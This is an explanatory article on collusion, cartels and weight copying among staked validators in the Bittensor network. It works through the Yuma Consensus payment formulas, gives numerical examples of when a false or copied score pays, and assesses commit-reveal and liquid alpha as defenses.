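# Collusion among staked evaluators who share financial interests with those they grade

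## What is a staked evaluator, and when does it share an interest with those it grades?

A staked evaluator is a person, firm or AI model that scores the work of others, and whose scores count in proportion to the tokens it has locked in a network. Tokens are tradable digital units whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The locked tokens, called the evaluator's stake, also entitle it to a share of the network's rewards. Some networks that pay for machine-learning work depend on staked evaluators. Bittensor is the largest of these by market value, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025). It grew out of a proposal in *BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021) for a market in which AI models score one another and the high scorers earn newly created tokens.

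Evaluators in such a network decide who earns what. They also have money in it, and little prevents them from owning some of the work they grade.

### Why the network counts tokens and not votes

Buyers ordinarily judge what they buy. A firm that gets a bad translation goes elsewhere next time. But Bittensor pays for work in newly created tokens, so no customer's satisfaction sets the payment directly. Some networks don't need judges because software can measure what they sell. *Yuma Consensus*, Bittensor's description of the algorithm that turns scores into pay, gives the example of file storage, where a network such as Filecoin can demand cryptographic proof that a computer still holds a file. Nobody has a comparable proof that a chatbot's answer was helpful, so someone has to send the models questions, grade the replies (mostly automatically, because there are so many), and report the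 grades to the ledger.

The ledger cannot verify that those grades are honest, because each evaluator computes its scores on its own machine, out of view. Rao and colleagues recognized this from the outset and expected most, if not all, participants to choose scores that raised their own rank. Using many evaluators makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the network then needs a rule for combining their scores.

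One vote per account does not work, because an evaluator that wants a hundred votes can open a hundred accounts. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot prevent this, except under unrealistic assumptions. Weighting votes by tokens removes the advantage of extra accounts, since a holder of 5,000 tokens has the same total weight in one account as across a hundred accounts of 50 each. In Bittensor, that split would leave the holder with no vote, because validators (the network's name for its evaluators) need a stake worth at least 1,000 tokens to vote.

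Stake-weighted voting therefore solves the problem of fake identities, but it does nothing to select good judges, because a rich evaluator with poor judgment outvotes a careful one with less money. Lui and Sun found that within subnets, the separate markets that make up Bittensor, validators' rewards correlated with their stake at about 0.80 to 0.95, but with their performance at only about 0.50. Much of the correlation with stake is by design, since the payment rules multiply scores by stake. The correlation with performance is hard to interpret because "performance" here meant agreement with the other validators, which is not the same as grading well. The data stop on February 12, 2025, just before a large change to the network's tokens, and Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, a company in the same field.

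### Bittensor's roles and the flow of its tokens

Each subnet has its own task, such as running AI models for users, storing data or making predictions. Its owner registers it and writes the scoring rules. Miners do the work, and validators score the miners. These terms come from cryptocurrency, but miners here do not create blocks and validators do not confirm them. According to Bittensor's introductory page *The network*, a subnet has room for 256 accounts by default, and the 128 with the most stake may act as validators.

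Most token holders do not want to grade. They can instead delegate, or lend their stake to a validator in return for part of what it earns. Bittensor's *Protocol Participants* gives the validator's usual commission as 0 to 18 percent of the earnings on delegated tokens. The validator votes with borrowed stake just as it does with its own, so it may cast a large vote while owning only a small part of the stake behind it.

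Two sorts of token are in play. The main one, TAO, has a cap of 21 million. The chain adds a block every 12 seconds and has created 0.5 TAO with each block since December 2025, when the rate halved, or about 3,600 TAO a day. In February 2025 Bittensor gave every subnet a token of its own as well, which goes by the general name of alpha. Anyone who stakes TAO in a subnet now swaps it for that subnet's alpha, at a price that a trading pool sets. TAO staked outside the subnets, in a common pool known as the root network, still carries some voting weight everywhere. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the formula:

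stake weight = alpha staked in the subnet + 0.18 × TAO staked on root

A validator with 10,000 of a subnet's alpha and 50,000 root TAO behind it has a weight of 19,000 in that subnet, 10,000 from the alpha and 9,000 from the TAO. In a subnet where it holds no alpha, its weight is only 9,000.

The new TAO supports the subnets' trading pools rather than going directly to the people who work in a subnet. According to Bittensor's *Emission*, each subnet's share has depended since June 2026 on the average price of its alpha. A later rule cuts the share of weaker subnets further. Miners, validators and owners receive alpha, which they can sell for TAO, so they all gain when the price of their subnet's alpha rises. This already gives the graders and the graded a mild common interest.

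Participants are paid in rounds, normally of 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. A young subnet creates up to one alpha per block for its participants, or up to 360 per round. The default division is now 18 percent to the owner, 41 percent to the miners, and 41 percent to the validators and those who stake with them. Many descriptions of Bittensor give this division as fixed, but Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* records an October 2026 upgrade that lets each owner reset it once a week within limits.

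| Recipient | Default share | Limits since October 2026 | Default amount from 360 alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet owner | 18% | 0–33% | 64.8 |
| Miners | 41% | at least 33% | 147.6 |
| Validators and stakers | 41% | at most 50% | 147.6 |

Holders of root TAO are paid first from the validators' share. The validators then deduct their commission, and the delegators receive the rest. What each miner and validator gets within these pools depends on the scores. Roughly, a miner earns more when validators with at least half the stake rate it highly, and a validator earns more when its own scores are close to the consensus.

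### Copying, cartels and overlapping interests

Suppose that validators A, B and C are grading a miner whose text summaries are poor.

B might copy the scores that A has put on the public ledger and submit them as its own, without looking at the summaries at all. This is called weight copying, and it doesn't need A's agreement. A may not know about it, and may well object. B saves the cost of grading, which Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* divides into the cost of running evaluations and the cost of developing a good method for them. B does not care which miner wins. The harm is indirect, because when fewer validators check the work, bad miners last longer and good newcomers wait longer for recognition.

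In a cartel, A and B agree to give high marks to the miner who did poor work and take part of its pay. Rao and colleagues call such a group a "cabal" of closely connected participants who evaluate one another falsely. Unlike a copier, cartel members must find one another, keep their promises and together hold enough stake to change the result. Their gain comes out of the rewards of miners who did better work.

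The definition of a cartel has to include the members' own profit, because validators can score jointly without gaining from it. A draft of Bittensor's *Code of conduct* defends a practice in which validators together assign all their scores to the subnet owner's account. The network then destroys the miners' pay for that round, and the owner receives none of it. Validators use this to cut off funding to subnets they regard as scams. Although it looks like perfect collusion on the ledger, it isn't a cartel under this definition because nobody receives the money.

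C, by contrast, secretly owns the miner and scores it generously, without needing an accomplice. C has an overlapping interest, meaning that it gains financially from a result it helps to decide. C may not be lying, since an evaluator that has built its own model may sincerely prefer tests on which that model does well.

Bittensor blocks the crudest versions. The chain deletes any score that a validator gives to its own account, with an exception for the subnet owner. Bittensor's *Miner Burn* explains that the network also withholds miners' pay when scores direct it to an account belonging to the subnet owner. But both rules depend on which accounts are involved, so neither applies if C registers its miner under an unconnected account. Douceur's point about identities applies to miners as much as to voters. Registering a miner costs money, and Bittensor added a collateral requirement in July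 2026, but neither requirement reveals who paid.

The three problems can make one another worse. If C's inflated score shifts the common verdict, B copies the error and adds its own stake to it without any wish to help C. But the problems call for different remedies. Keeping scores sealed until everyone has submitted (commit-reveal) makes it hard for B to copy. It does little to stop a cartel, whose members can tell one another their scores in private, and nothing to stop C, who doesn't need to see anyone else's score.

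### Why ground truth matters

Whether anybody can catch C depends largely on the task. Suppose a miner forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain for Wednesday. By Thursday everyone knows whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can work out how good the miner is. If a validator gave top marks to a bad forecaster, there is public evidence against it. The observed weather is the ground truth, a correct answer that does not come from the evaluators.

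No later event will show what score a summary of a news article deserved. Two honest graders may give it 0.6 and 0.8 because one values brevity and the other completeness. If C also gives it 0.8, the score could reflect either self-interest or the same taste as the second grader's. A long record helps somewhat, since C's scores should repeatedly lean towards one miner, but so would the scores of someone who liked that miner's style. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, makes the same distinction, with weather prediction on the verifiable side and image generation and text summaries on the other.

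Bittensor's developers accept that collusion is harder to detect when tasks are subjective. In their simulations, the more the honest validators' scores varied, the more useful work the honest side had to supply just to keep its share of the stake.

Without ground truth, the network treats the verdict of the majority of stake as correct and pays validators for being close to it. This is sensible if most of the stake is honest and the honest evaluators can recognize good work. Bittensor states the first condition as an assumption. Under this scheme, validators earn money by predicting what the others will report, and the best way to do this is usually, but not always, to look at the work.

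There is some middle ground. A network can slip occasional test items, to which it already knows the answer, in among the ordinary ones.

### When a false score pays

For an evaluator that cares only about expected income, all of this reduces to one comparison. A false score pays when

G > L + p × F

where G is the gain from outside the evaluator's ordinary rewards, L is the amount of those rewards that it loses by scoring falsely, p is the probability that the network catches it, and F is the penalty if it does. With G = 100 tokens, L = 30, p = 0.1 and F = 500, the cost is 30 + 0.1 × 500 = 80, and the false score makes a profit of 20.

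G differs across the three problems. For a miner's secret owner, G is the extra miner pay, and for a cartel member it is only that member's share of the cartel's gains. For a copier, G is the grading cost it avoids, which *Weight Copying in Bittensor* treats as a fixed sum saved each round the validator does no evaluation.

The term p × F is the expected penalty from test items. Opentensor notes that if test items appear with probability p, a penalty on the order of 1/p removes the profit from dishonest work, however rare the tests are. In the example above, the expected penalty has to cover the remaining 70 tokens of gain, which requires a penalty of 700 tokens if one item in ten is a test and 7,000 if one in a hundred is. A network can hardly collect more than the evaluator has locked up. Opentensor left the idea for future work.

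In Bittensor's standard scoring rules this term is close to zero. The formulas cut a dishonest validator's claim on future rewards. The developers call this "slashing" the validator's voting stake, though elsewhere the word means confiscating tokens. The lost rewards belong under L, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from L, which shrinks when the other validators are scoring falsely in the same direction. Null Consensus, an optional scheme on Bittensor's list of coming upgrades, would pay validators in proportion to stake alone. Their rewards in a round would then not depend on their scores, so L in this sense would be zero.

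Defenders of stake-weighted voting can reply that the stake itself deters false scores, because a subnet's token should fall if the subnet pays for bad work. How much it deters them depends on who owns the tokens. Suppose the false score in the example also reduces the total value of the subnet's alpha by 1,000. A validator that owns a fifth of the alpha loses 200, far more than the 20 it stood to make. Another validator votes with the same share, but delegators own 95 percent of it. This validator loses only 10, so it still profits from the false score. The delegators lose the other 190, and their remedy is to move their stake elsewhere if they notice.

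## How does Bittensor turn validators' scores into pay?

At the end of every round, the blockchain runs Yuma Consensus, which uses the validators' stakes and scores to calculate how much to pay each miner and validator. This calculation determines how much income a validator loses by scoring falsely.

In a small example, validators A, B and C score two miners, X and Y. C owns Y through an account with no visible link to its own. A and B grade honestly and both score X much higher, though by slightly different margins. C gives its entire score to Y.

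| Validator | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 30% | 0 | 1 |

The example leaves out the subnet owner's cut and divides the rest equally between miners and validators, as Bittensor does by default. It also omits the smoothing over time described later in this section.

### From scores to miners' pay

The chain first removes scores it does not accept, such as a validator's score for its own account. It then scales the rest so that each validator's scores add up to 1, and these scaled scores are the validator's weights. Because of the scaling, a validator cannot gain influence by giving higher scores overall and can only move weight from one miner to another. By default, Bittensor also leaves out validators that have not updated their weights for 5,000 blocks (about 17 hours), so the stake shares in the formulas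 are shares of active stake. If A stopped updating its weights for a day, C's share would rise from 30 to 50 percent.

Write Sᵢ for validator i's share of the active stake and Wᵢⱼ for the weight that validator i gives miner j. The chain then finds each miner's consensus weight:

Mⱼ = the largest w for which the validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w hold at least κ of the stake

The threshold κ (kappa) is 0.5 by default, so the consensus weight is the highest weight that at least half the stake supports. It can be found by adding up validators' stakes, from the most generous validator to the least, until the total reaches half. C gave Y a weight of 1 but holds only 30 percent of the stake. Adding B, who gave Y 0.2, brings the total to 60 percent, so Y's consensus weight is 0.2. A gave X a weight of 0.9 and holds 40 percent of the stake. Adding B, who gave X 0.8, brings the total to 70 percent, so X's consensus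 weight is 0.8.

This is a median weighted by stake, so it doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is. C could have given Y 0.3 or 1, and the consensus weight would have been 0.2 either way. This protection depends on the threshold κ. If κ were 0.3, C alone could have set Y's consensus weight at 1. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, only the network's central governance can change κ, not a subnet's owner.

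Clipping comes next. The chain cuts every weight above the consensus weight down to it:

W′ᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, Mⱼ)

C's weight on Y falls from 1 to 0.2. A's weight on X also falls, from 0.9 to 0.8, although A did nothing wrong. The chain discards the excess and does not move it to another miner.

A miner's rank is the sum of its clipped weights, each multiplied by the stake behind it. Its share of the miners' pay, which Bittensor calls its incentive, is its rank divided by the total of all ranks:

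Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × W′ᵢⱼ

Iⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ

For the two miners this gives:

- X: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56
- Y: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16

The ranks add up to 0.72, so Y receives 0.16 / 0.72, or 22.2 percent of the miners' pay. Without clipping it would have received 40 percent.

Y still receives more than the 16.7 percent it would have received if C had scored as B did, at 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y. C's clipped weight on Y is 0.2 in both cases, so the difference comes from X. By giving X nothing, C lowers X's rank from 0.80 to 0.56, and clipping never raises a low score. A minority cannot pull down an honest miner's consensus weight, as Bittensor's description of the algorithm points out, but it can pull down the miner's pay, because the rank uses a validator's own weight wherever it lies below the consensus. Clipping therefore protects miners better against inflated scores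 for their rivals than against low scores for themselves.

Clipping can also leave every miner unpaid. If three validators each hold a third of the stake and each puts all its weight on a different miner, no miner has the support of half the stake, so every consensus weight is zero. When no miner earns anything in a round, the chain pays the miners' half to the validators.

### From scores to validators' pay

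So far C's false score has gained it something. The loss comes through bonds. A bond is a validator's claim on part of the validator rewards tied to one miner, and the validator earns it by scoring that miner (which also gives it a financial interest in the miner's success). The chain first decides which weight to use for the bonds:

W″ᵢⱼ = (1 − β) × Wᵢⱼ + β × W′ᵢⱼ

Here β is the bonds penalty, a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the validator's original weight counts in full, and at 1 only the clipped weight counts. Bittensor's *bonds_penalty* gives 1 as the default. Subnet owners may lower it, and they can have honest reasons to do so, because validators can stray from the consensus without cheating. A validator with little stake may get slower service from miners and be able to test only some of them, and another may deliberately favor promising newcomers.

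A validator's bond in a miner, for a single round, is its share of all the stake-weighted support for that miner. Its dividend is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by what the miner earned:

ΔBᵢⱼ = (Sᵢ × W″ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ (Sₖ × W″ₖⱼ)

Dᵢ = Σⱼ ΔBᵢⱼ × Iⱼ

With the full penalty, A holds 57.1 percent of the bonds in X, B holds 42.9 percent and C holds none. In Y, A holds 25 percent and B and C hold 37.5 percent each. C has 30 percent of the stake but receives 8.3 percent of the validators' pool, which is 37.5 percent of the 22.2 percent tied to Y. A receives 50 percent of the pool and B receives 41.7 percent.

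There is a shorter way to the same figures. With the full penalty and no smoothing, the miners' ranks cancel out of the formula, leaving

Dᵢ = (Sᵢ × Tᵢ) / Σₖ (Sₖ × Tₖ)

where Tᵢ is the total of validator i's weights after clipping, which Bittensor calls validator trust. It is 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C. In other words, a validator's dividend depends on its stake and on how much of its scoring survives clipping, compared with the same product for the others. C lost four fifths of its weight.

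| | C scores 0 / 1 | C scores 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y's share of miners' pay | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| C's share of dividends | 8.3% | 31.3% |
| C's share of both pools together | 15.3% | 24.0% |

Suppose each pool receives the default 147.6 alpha, leaving aside the part that goes to holders of root TAO. The false score then brings C's miner an extra 8.2 alpha (G in the earlier inequality) but costs C 33.8 alpha in dividends (L), so C would have done much better to score as B did.

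This result depends less on the bonds penalty than on the sizes of the two pools. With a penalty of zero, C's share of dividends would be 16.7 percent and its combined share 19.4 percent, still below the 23.4 percent it would earn by matching B. Even then, C would hold no bond in X, the miner with most of the pay. With the false score, Y gains 5.6 percent of the miners' pool and C loses 22.9 percent of the validators' pool, so the false score would become profitable if the miners' pool were a little over four times as large as the validators'.

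The calculation also assumes that C keeps its whole dividend. If delegators instead own all of C's stake and C charges an 18 percent commission, the top of the usual range, C loses only 6.1 of the 33.8 alpha. C still keeps all of the extra 8.2 alpha that Y earns, so it profits by about 2 alpha a round from the false score, and the delegators bear the rest of the loss.

When A and B disagree, C's vote settles which of them is nearer the consensus. If C sides with A and scores the miners 0.9 and 0.1, Y gets 10.3 percent of the miners' pay. If C sides with B, Y gets 16.7 percent. C's dividend is about 31 percent either way. The formulas penalize C for leaving the range of honest opinion, but within that range it can pick the opinion that suits its miner.

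### Smoothing and the newer bond rule

In practice, the chain does not replace a validator's bonds each round. It blends the new bond with the old one:

Bᵢⱼ(t) = α × ΔBᵢⱼ + (1 − α) × Bᵢⱼ(t − 1)

The smoothing rate α (unrelated to alpha tokens) defaults to 0.1, so a tenth of the bond comes from the current round and the rest from past rounds. When a validator stops scoring a miner that others still support, the validator's bond in that miner takes about seven rounds, or a little over eight hours, to halve. The smoothed bond replaces ΔBᵢⱼ in the dividend formula.

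Bittensor says smoothing is meant to prevent abrupt changes and reward validators that discover good miners early. Smoothing also delays C's punishment. Suppose C has matched B's scores for a long time and then switches to 0 and 1. Miners' pay is not smoothed, so Y's share rises to 22.2 percent at once, while C's dividend falls only from 31.3 to 29.3 percent. C's combined share rises from 24.0 to 25.8 percent in the first round, stays above its original level in the second, and falls below it in the third. If C then returns to honest scoring, its bonds recover as slowly as they fell, so a validator that stays in the subnet loses more than it gained. The delayed loss does not deter a validator that was about to leave anyway.

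The default penalty weakens the reward for discovering a miner early. Until validators holding half the stake have given a new miner some weight, the miner's consensus weight is zero. The chain clips the discovering validator's weight to zero as well, and with the full penalty, that validator earns no bond for the discovery. A subnet owner who wants to reward discovery has to lower the penalty, which also reduces what validators lose by giving false scores.

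The original bond rule had a more serious fault. Bittensor explains that the chain redistributed the bonds in a miner only when validators with at least half the stake were scoring it. Otherwise the old bonds froze, sometimes for months. If the miner became important again, validators that had long stopped evaluating it collected the rewards, while those still evaluating it received little. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide*, rounding errors also penalized small validators merely for being small, and some received no bond in miners they had scored.

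Yuma Consensus 3 addresses both faults. It is optional, with no deadline for adoption, so subnets can differ in how they pay validators. The steps up to the miners' pay stay the same. After that, according to Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled*, a bond records the validator's own weight on a miner, without mixing in its stake. The chain smooths these bonds, scales them so that the bonds in each miner add up to 1, and multiplies them by the miner's pay. It then multiplies each validator's total by its stake and rescales the results. In the example, this lowers C's share of dividends only slightly, from 8.3 to 7.8 percent. If the owner turns on a further option, each pair of validator and miner can also have its own smoothing rate.

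Bittensor's *Hyperparameters* lists the switch to the new version, the smoothing rate and the bonds penalty among the settings an owner controls. An owner with an interest in a miner could therefore reduce the cost of favoring it, although the change would be visible on the chain.

### The collusion model in the original proposal

Rao and colleagues proposed a market in which participants grade one another. The simplest rule sets each participant's rank to the stake-weighted sum of the scores it receives and issues new tokens in proportion to rank. Under that rule, a cabal whose members score only one another does as well as everyone else. With 49 percent of the stake, it would collect 49 percent of the new tokens indefinitely without doing anything useful.

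Their remedy was to multiply each participant's rank by a trust score. Trust was high for participants that most of the stake supported, directly or through a chain of scores, and low for the rest. To test the idea they reduced the network to two groups that give each other no weight at all, an honest one with 51 percent of the stake and a cabal with 49 percent. With s as a group's share of the stake, its trust and pay are

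T = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (s − 0.5)))

pay ∝ s × T

In the first round, trust is 0.525 for the honest group and 0.475 for the cabal. The cabal therefore receives 46.5 percent of the new tokens, less than its share of the stake. Each round adds new tokens equal to a tenth of the existing supply, so the cabal's share of the stake drops to 48.8 percent. This lowers its trust further, and the decline speeds up. The cabal holds 41 percent of the stake after 11 rounds and about 0.01 percent after 100.

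This calculation takes only a few lines and doesn't simulate a network. It assumes that the cabal never buys more tokens, although Rao and colleagues note that it could survive by continually adding stake. It also assumes that no honest participant gives a cabal member any weight. C in the example would not meet that assumption, since A and B both think Y's work is worth something. Finally, it assumes that no honest stake sits idle. The proposal included a method for scaling down idle stake, which would otherwise weaken the honest side. The present chain uses the simpler method of leaving inactive validators out.

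Unlike the original proposal, Yuma Consensus corrects scores miner by miner, so a miner with some genuine support can keep the pay that support justifies. It also pays validators for scoring. The original proposal offered no separate reward for grading, and the reason to score a useful participant highly was to get a quicker answer from it.

Both designs, and the developers' later simulations, assume that honest participants hold most of the stake. The two-group calculation makes this assumption easy to miss because it labels one group honest, but none of its variables measures the quality of anyone's work. If the labels are swapped, the same code reduces the honest group from 49 percent to about 0.01 percent.

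### What the formulas reward

Yuma Consensus uses only the validators' weights and stakes, so it cannot measure honesty. It pays validators for agreeing with the weights backed by other stake.

An illustration in Bittensor's own documentation makes this clearer than the case of C, because nobody in it need be cheating. Three validators score three miners:

| Validator | Share of stake | Scores for the three miners | Weight left after clipping | Share of dividends |
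|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40% | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 | 35.8% |
| V2 | 35% | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.8 | 41.8% |
| V3 | 25% | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.6 | 22.4% |

The consensus weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The last two columns follow from the formulas above, with the full penalty and no smoothing. V2 earns more than V1 despite having less stake, because its scores are closer to the middle. V2 may be the better judge, but if the first miner really is the best of the three, V1 has lost money for being the only one to see it. Likewise, if Y's work were superior and A and B were using an outdated test, the chain would still cut C's dividend to 8.3 percent.

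Agreement tracks quality only if the validators holding most of the stake grade honestly and make different mistakes. If they make the same mistake, the median includes it, and a validator that corrects for it loses income. The formulas also don't depend on how a validator arrived at its scores, so one that guesses the others' scores without testing any miners receives the same dividend as one with equal stake and bonds that reaches those scores by grading.

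## Why can copying other validators' scores pay better than grading?

A copier avoids the cost of grading. If it copies well, it also earns a higher dividend per token than the validators that grade, because it can see all their scores before submitting its own.

### How a copier gets closer to the consensus

Suppose validators A, B and C each hold 30 percent of a subnet's stake. They grade three miners honestly, and their scores differ slightly. Validator D holds the other 10 percent and tests no miners. It waits for the others' scores to appear on the public ledger. It then computes the stake-weighted median for each miner, as Yuma Consensus does to find the consensus weight, and submits the result.

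| Validator | Share of stake | Scores for the three miners | Weight left after clipping | Share of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.9 | 29.7% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.9 | 29.7% |
| C | 30% | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.9 | 29.7% |
| D (copier) | 10% | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 1 | 11.0% |

The consensus weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each honest validator rates one miner 0.1 above the consensus and loses that 0.1 to clipping. D loses nothing, so it earns 11 percent more per token than the others. D's scores may be the most accurate of the four, since the median cancels individual errors, but they add no new information to the ledger.

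If D instead copied a single validator, it would keep 0.9 of its weight, like that validator, and gain only the saved cost of grading. Learn Bittensor's *Weight Copying*, a page on an educational site about the network, makes the same distinction but describes the better method as averaging all scores. The average also works in this example, but one extreme score can pull it away from the median.

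D has an advantage only when the honest validators disagree. If A, B and C gave identical scores, D would earn the same per token as they do. *Proof-of-Weights*, a proposal by Inference Labs, which runs a Bittensor subnet, describes copying as an optimal strategy in subnets where validators differ widely in how much of their weight remains after clipping.

New validators have a further reason to copy. *Weight Copying*, from the network data site Taostats, explains that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator needs good returns to attract delegators, but it struggles to earn those returns if miners don't answer its requests. Copying other validators' scores lets it earn good returns even when miners ignore it.

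*Weight Copying in Bittensor* puts the general point as a proposition. Hold the other validators' scores fixed, and write S for a validator's stake, w for its weight on a miner, and K for the sum of the others' weights on that miner, each multiplied by its stake. The validator's new bond in the miner is S × w / (S × w + K). As w rises, the bond grows at the rate

S × K / (S × w + K)²

which is always positive. A validator below the consensus therefore earns more by raising its weight, while clipping removes anything above the consensus. Opentensor concludes that the best score for each miner in a single round is the consensus weight.

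The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the bonds penalty is 1, that none of the validator's weights exceeds the consensus, and that the validator's own scores do not affect what miners earn. It also raises each weight separately, although real weights must add up to 1, so raising one lowers another. The short dividend formula derived earlier supports the same conclusion without the assumption about miners' earnings, at least for a validator too small to move the consensus and with no smoothing. In that formula, the dividend rises with the total weight that remains after clipping. This total can't exceed 1, and D reaches 1 by matching the consensus.

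### Sealing scores until they are old

Bittensor's main defense is commit-reveal, which each subnet's owner can switch on or off. In the version Opentensor proposed in 2024, a validator first sends the chain a hash of its scores, a short code computed from the scores that does not disclose them. After a deadline, it sends the scores themselves, and the chain accepts them only if they produce the same hash. The validator also mixes a fresh random number into each hash. Otherwise, identical scores would always produce the same hash, and a copier that recognized a hash from an earlier round would know the scores.

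This version had a loophole. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that a validator could wait for the others to open their scores, then open its own only if that would help it. The fourth version opens all scores automatically, using time-lock encryption. Each validator encrypts its scores so that they can be unlocked only with a particular future value from drand, an outside network that publishes random numbers. Bittensor says drand publishes a new one every three seconds. Nobody can decrypt the scores until the right number appears, and then the chain decrypts them itself.

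The loophole may not have closed completely. According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, the chain accepts either a time-locked submission or the older kind of hash, which the validator must open by hand. A validator that chose the hash could apparently still see the others' scores and then withhold its own.

Commit-reveal was off by default in October 2025 and is now on by default for new subnets. The standard delay is one round, and an owner can extend it to up to 100 rounds, or five days, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*. With a longer delay, miners' pay depends on older scores. The chain could also remove a new miner before its first scores count, so the owner has to lengthen the period during which new miners are safe from removal. Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* (2024), a draft amendment to the network's rules, objects that the delay keeps miners from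 promptly seeing how well they are doing, and that copiers may learn to predict the sealed scores.

Sealing does not stop D from copying. It forces D to copy old scores, and these lose money only if the miners' relative quality has changed in the meantime. Suppose D submits the old consensus of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while A, B and C submit fresh scores with the same small errors as before:

| Consensus now | Weight each honest validator keeps | Weight D keeps | D's dividend per token, compared with theirs |
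|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 (no change) | 0.9 | 1 | 11% more |
| 0.45 / 0.3 / 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 6% more |
| 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% less |

D breaks even when 0.1 of the total weight has moved between miners, the same amount that each honest validator loses to clipping. In a subnet where honest validators disagree more, the miners' quality has to change more before copying old scores pays less than grading. Subjective tasks are therefore the hardest to protect in this way, unless the miners' quality also changes quickly.

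In August 2026 Bittensor still described commit-reveal as making weight copying "impossible", but a caveat on the same page contradicts this. If miners' rankings are too static, old scores remain accurate and "nothing can prevent weight copying". Bittensor advises subnet owners to demand continuous improvement from miners. That suits a contest to build better models, but an owner whose subnet is meant to provide the same reliable service every day has no such reason to keep its rankings changing.

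*Weight Copying in Bittensor* also offers a proof that sealing makes copying pay less than grading. In its Proposition 2, every validator except the copier is honest and observes the same thing. A fair coin decides each round which of two sets of scores they submit. The copier bases its scores on the previous round's set, so it is wrong half the time. If being wrong costs it at least ε, it loses at least ε/2 a round on average, so grading pays better as long as grading costs less than ε/2 a round.

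The result assumes the changes in quality that commit-reveal needs. It shows that such changes can make copying unprofitable, but not that they occur in real subnets. It also covers only one round, and Opentensor lists extending it to many rounds as an open problem. The proof has a gap because it requires only that the best available dividends in the two situations differ by more than ε. They could differ by that much even if the same scores were best in both, and then the copier would lose nothing. The proof needs the stronger condition that scores suited to one situation earn at least ε less than the best scores in the other.

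### What the 2024 simulation found

To see how much real scores change, Opentensor replayed the scores and stakes from 30 subnets over just under two days in May 2024. It added an artificial validator with 5 percent of the stake in each subnet that always submitted the latest consensus visible to it. It varied the delay up to about a day and compared the copier's dividend per token with the median validator's.

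| Shortest delay at which the copier earned less than the median | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1 round (1.2 hours) | 5 |
| 3–7 rounds (3.6–8.4 hours) | 6 |
| 9–13 rounds (10.8–15.6 hours) | 7 |
| 19 rounds (22.8 hours) | 2 |
| None found | 10 |

Today's standard delay of one round would thus have been enough on only five of the 30 subnets. On most subnets, the copier's return leveled off once the delay reached about five rounds. On a few, it sometimes rose as the delay grew, which Opentensor could not explain.

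Falling below the median return gives delegators a reason to leave the copier, but it does not make the copier stop. If the copier instead delegated its tokens to a working validator at an 18 percent commission, it would keep 82 percent of that validator's return, so copying is the better choice as long as it yields more than 82 percent of the median. The copier stayed above that level on all 30 subnets, though on five of them a long enough delay reduced its return to about 95 percent of the median. But many validators charge less than 18 percent, and if the copier could delegate to one that charged 5 percent, it would break even at 95 percent.

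Comparing a copier's return with the median overstates how well commit-reveal deters copying by validators that already grade, because it leaves out the cost of grading. If grading costs a validator 10 percent of its dividends, it profits more by copying, even if copying earns only 95 percent of the median return.

The median may be an unreliable measure of honest validators' returns. Opentensor wrote the paper because some validators were already copying, and the simulation did not remove them from the comparison group. Liu, Yu and Steeves reported in *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a poster based on the same period, that a delay of up to 18 hours reduced the copier's relative return by 0 to 11 percent, depending on the subnet. Copiers' returns were lower where the median validator kept more of its weight after clipping, as the example of A, B, C and D would suggest.

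### Liquid alpha

Because commit-reveal alone left copying worthwhile, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed a second measure, called liquid alpha, to increase copiers' losses. It gives each miner its own α, the smoothing rate for validators' bonds. By default, α is 0.7 for miners in the bottom quarter by consensus weight and 0.9 for those in the top quarter, with an S-shaped curve between them. This is meant to give validators that recognize a rising miner early a larger advantage over those that arrive late. Opentensor presents the method as a heuristic and tests it, but does not prove that it works.

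The first test had four miners and three validators. One honest validator held 98 percent of the stake, while a second honest validator and a copier held 1 percent each. The copier's scores were five rounds old. One miner improved over three rounds while another declined by the same amount.

When the improving miner's share of the scores rose by 0.5, the copier's share of dividends in the fifth round was 0.0071 without liquid alpha and 0.0053 with it. That is a reduction of about 25 percent, although Opentensor reports it as 33 percent. When the miner's share rose by only 0.1, the reduction was 6 percent, and from the eighth round onward, liquid alpha helped the copier. Liquid alpha was therefore least effective when scores changed little, which is also when commit-reveal is least effective.

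Opentensor then replayed three days of data from May 2024. On eight subnets, liquid alpha shortened the delay needed to make copiers earn less than honest validators. The delay fell from 15 rounds to 7 on two of them, and by only 2 rounds on three others. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because Opentensor chose the best lower limit for α for each subnet from the same data and left out subnets where neither measure discouraged copying.

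The results also depend on the days chosen. In the May paper, no delay was long enough on subnet 13. In the July paper, which used about one more day of data, a delay of 5 rounds was enough on that subnet even without liquid alpha.

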